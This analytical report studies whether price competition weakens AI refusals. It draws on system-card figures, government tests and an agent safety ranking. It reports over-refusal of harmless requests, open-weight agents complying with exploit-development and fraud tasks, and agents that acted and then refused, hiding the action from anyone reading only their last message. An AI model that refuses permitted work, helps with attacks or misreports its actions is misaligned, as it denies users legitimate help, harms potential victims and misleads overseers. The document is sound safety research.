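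Multiplying the scores doesn't remove every trade-off. If a full answer breaks the policy only slightly and scores 0.7 for safety, its total is 0.7, which beats the general explanation. The model's strictness therefore depends on the policy and on how harshly the grader marks borderline answers. OpenAI also changed the policy so that its models can give general answers to some requests about wrongdoing that they used to refuse, as long as the answer wouldn't make the harm materially easier.

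Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, which used a training setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini, only the safety training differed. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many ways. For each of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts, three to five people rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them:

| Pair | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
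|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence about the method. In that comparison, safety stayed about the same, helpfulness rose a lot, and mistakes became milder, with 33% fewer answers rated clearly unsafe. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

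Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how OpenAI defined helpfulness. Its automated grader gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice or a suitable alternative a higher one. The controlled model gained more than a point out of four on malicious prompts. Better-written refusals could account for much of that gain, though they are still a real improvement.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to make this change, since voters strongly dislike refusals. The more appealing model was also at least as safe, which suggests that developers can please users without giving up good refusals. The exception was that the new model did slightly worse in the controlled test on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

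Other developers have moved the same way. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic had already described preferring answers that were both helpful and within policy when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) described a growing line of research on explanations and safer alternatives. Its method is meant to keep a model's refusals in place while making them more constructive. It isn't clear whether OpenAI trained its GPT-6 models with the 2025 reward or a revised one.

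### Refusals from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's system cards contain the longest record of both errors. The company ran the tests itself and may have changed the prompts between releases.

In 2025 Anthropic's models became safer on openly harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4 handled 97.27% of these requests safely and Opus 4.1 handled 98.76%. By November the figure for Opus 4.5 was 99.78%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. The failure rate fell from 2.73% to 0.22% in about six months.

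Opus 4.5 needlessly refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Commercial pressure should have lowered this rate, since needless refusals are more visible than answers to harmful requests. The new refusals were mostly on sensitive subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

Rates this low depend as much on the test as on the model. Sonnet 4.6's 32% refusal rate on RefusalBench is more than a hundred times the rate Anthropic found for Opus 4.5. They are different models, but most of the gap is probably because RefusalBench's harmless prompts are closer to dangerous subjects.

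The cards from the first half of 2026 mostly report further progress. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 generally matched or beat Opus 4.7 in areas including harmful requests and child safety. *Claude Fable 5* reports very few needless refusals, but some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed these by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, while it worked on the training. A business using the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so it wouldn't automatically get that fix.

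In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 still handled harmful requests well and had "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of any recent model. The company has also promoted fewer refusals as a benefit in other places, including its marketing of Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

Opus 5.5, released in September during the price war, had weaker results on harmful requests, making it the first in this series to look more permissive. The timing fits the theory that competition weakens refusals. However, Anthropic also gave the model the safeguards that, as Nolan notes, it had reserved for Fable 5.1. If Anthropic relies more on classifiers to stop misuse, it has less need to train the model itself to refuse, and that would produce the same results even without price competition.

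Results from independent tests can't yet be compared over time, because each test uses its own prompts and a different set of models. In July 2025, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* found that safety scores differed significantly between models and between subjects. A model's average can therefore hide a weak area, as Fable 5's did.

### Open-weight models

Once a company publishes a model's parameters, other people can run the model without the company's classifiers. The only protection that comes with an open-weight model is the refusals it learned in post-training, and people can easily remove those too.

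The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models of this kind. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. The announcement is hardly neutral, since it quotes the commerce secretary on American dominance and calls the Chinese systems "adversary AI", but a difference of 86 percentage points is too large for tone to explain.

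Ten months later, the results for another Chinese developer were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when testers tried to get around its refusals. But it refused none of ten longer tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop software exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI ran the American models with their classifiers on, so it's unclear how much of the gap between them and GLM-5.2 comes from post-training.

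*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations in agent tasks.

Arena's agent safety ranking of 3 December 2026 compares more open-weight models on the same test. The test uses 735 requests that a model should refuse, which Arena took from about 180,000 real conversations. They involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each of 15 open-weight models received every request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models graded whether the model had helped.

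On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, did best at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from another Chinese developer, complied in 44.2% of runs, while the other fourteen models averaged about 13%. Each model had 3,675 runs, so chance can't explain a spread this wide.

The models sometimes responded differently to the same request across five runs. Counting every request they complied with at least once raises average compliance to 28.8%, and to 68.3% for MiniMax's model. If each of that model's runs had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests (1 − 0.558⁵ ≈ 0.95). But it refused almost a third of them all five times, so it has evidently learned to refuse some kinds of request and not others. Across all the models, compliance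 was higher for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%).

In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action. Someone who read only its last message would think it had done nothing. This is a failure of honesty as well as refusal, similar to that of the agents that report unfinished work as done.

When a model began by using a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by writing a reply. A model that is going to refuse will usually start with words anyway, so this difference doesn't show that making agents explain themselves before they act would reduce compliance.

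The ranking measures whether models refuse harmful requests, but not whether they also refuse harmless ones. Inkling 2 Small may be good at recognising harmful requests, or it may refuse a lot of harmless ones too. Arena calls this version a preview.

Leading Chinese developers publish safety results for few of their models. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research company SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine of these developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, but a buyer who wanted to choose a model by the quality of its refusals would have had almost no published results to use.

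### Cheap models and flagships

If price competition weakens refusals, a company's cheapest models are a natural place to look for the damage. The available comparisons don't show a consistent difference:

| Cheaper or smaller model | Compared with | Refusals and safeguards | Honesty and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Other Anthropic models of 2025 | Lighter safeguards than Sonnet 4.5 | Low hallucination rate for its size |
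| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Refused 0.05% of harmless requests, against 0.13% | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Recent Opus and Mythos models | n/a | Less well aligned |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Same tier of safeguards | n/a |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Refused 89% of clearly dangerous prompts, against 93% | n/a |

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* says the small model compares favourably with the company's other models on safety. Anthropic released Haiku under the second of its AI Safety Levels, which are tiers of protection for increasingly dangerous capabilities. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* puts that more expensive model in the stricter third tier. A less capable model can do less damage, so Haiku's lighter protection isn't necessarily a way to save money.

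Sonnet 5 is the clearest case of a cheaper model doing worse. In its card for the model, Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 falls short of recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment, but improves markedly on hallucination and sycophancy over Sonnet 4.6, the model it replaced. Anthropic also found that, in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably and refused more harmless ones too. If Anthropic had been loosening its cheap models to please customers, Sonnet 5 would have refused fewer requests of both kinds.

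NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra has 550 billion parameters, and its Nemotron Super has 120 billion. Neither refused any harmless prompts on RefusalBench, but Super failed to refuse 11% of the clearly dangerous ones, compared with 7% for Ultra. A different panel of judges graded Ultra, which could account for the four-point gap.

There is less evidence about OpenAI's models. The American models CAISI tested in 2025 included the inexpensive GPT-5-mini, but the 8% figure combines its results with those of the others. The controlled test shows that safe completions can work in a model like o4-mini, although Yuan and colleagues thought the method suited stronger models especially well.

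Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often attacks get past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs more than five times as much per token. The difference in rates could reflect price or how much work Google and OpenAI each put into this risk.

### Price or something else

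Anyone can download the 15 models in Arena's ranking, so a developer that charges for access may have to compete with other companies selling the same model. These developers probably face about as much price pressure as any. The worst model complied about twelve times as often as the best, but most of the others must have been much closer to the best. This suggests that price pressure isn't enough to make companies neglect refusals, because if it were, most of the models should have done badly.

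Size doesn't explain the spread either, since a model sold as "Small" came first. National law doesn't explain it, since MiniMax's model complied five times as often as Moonshot's and both companies are Chinese. Law could still contribute to the broader gap between countries. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst on another new tracker, and many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

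Distillation might contribute to low refusal rates. Winzheng's *Anthropic Publishes 154-Page Threat Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of distilling models, counting more than 150 million instances. A model trained on a rival's answers to coding and maths questions can learn those skills, but it gets few examples of refusals because few of those questions call for one. Unless the company adds safety training of its own, the copy may be nearly as capable as the original and much less likely to refuse requests. This is speculation, because nobody has traced the refusals of any of these models to its training data. Price competition could still be a factor, since copying is a cheap way to catch up.

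That leaves company policy, which has the most direct evidence. Grok and Gemini refuse nearly all clearly dangerous prompts, so both can recognise danger, and their very different treatment of dual-use prompts looks like a choice about what to refuse. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its refusals within a few months. The market still affects policy, since a company may refuse only as much as it thinks customers want, and DeepSeek may have decided that safety training wouldn't sell more models. But price can't have forced that decision in 2025, because CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use.

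Arena plans to run its test on closed models next. If it includes several from each company, readers could compare Haiku with Fable and Luna with Astra on the same requests. If price has an effect, the cheaper model should comply more often at most companies. To rule out size as the cause, Arena would also need to test successive models that are about equally capable but differ in price. It would also need to add harmless requests so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing more.
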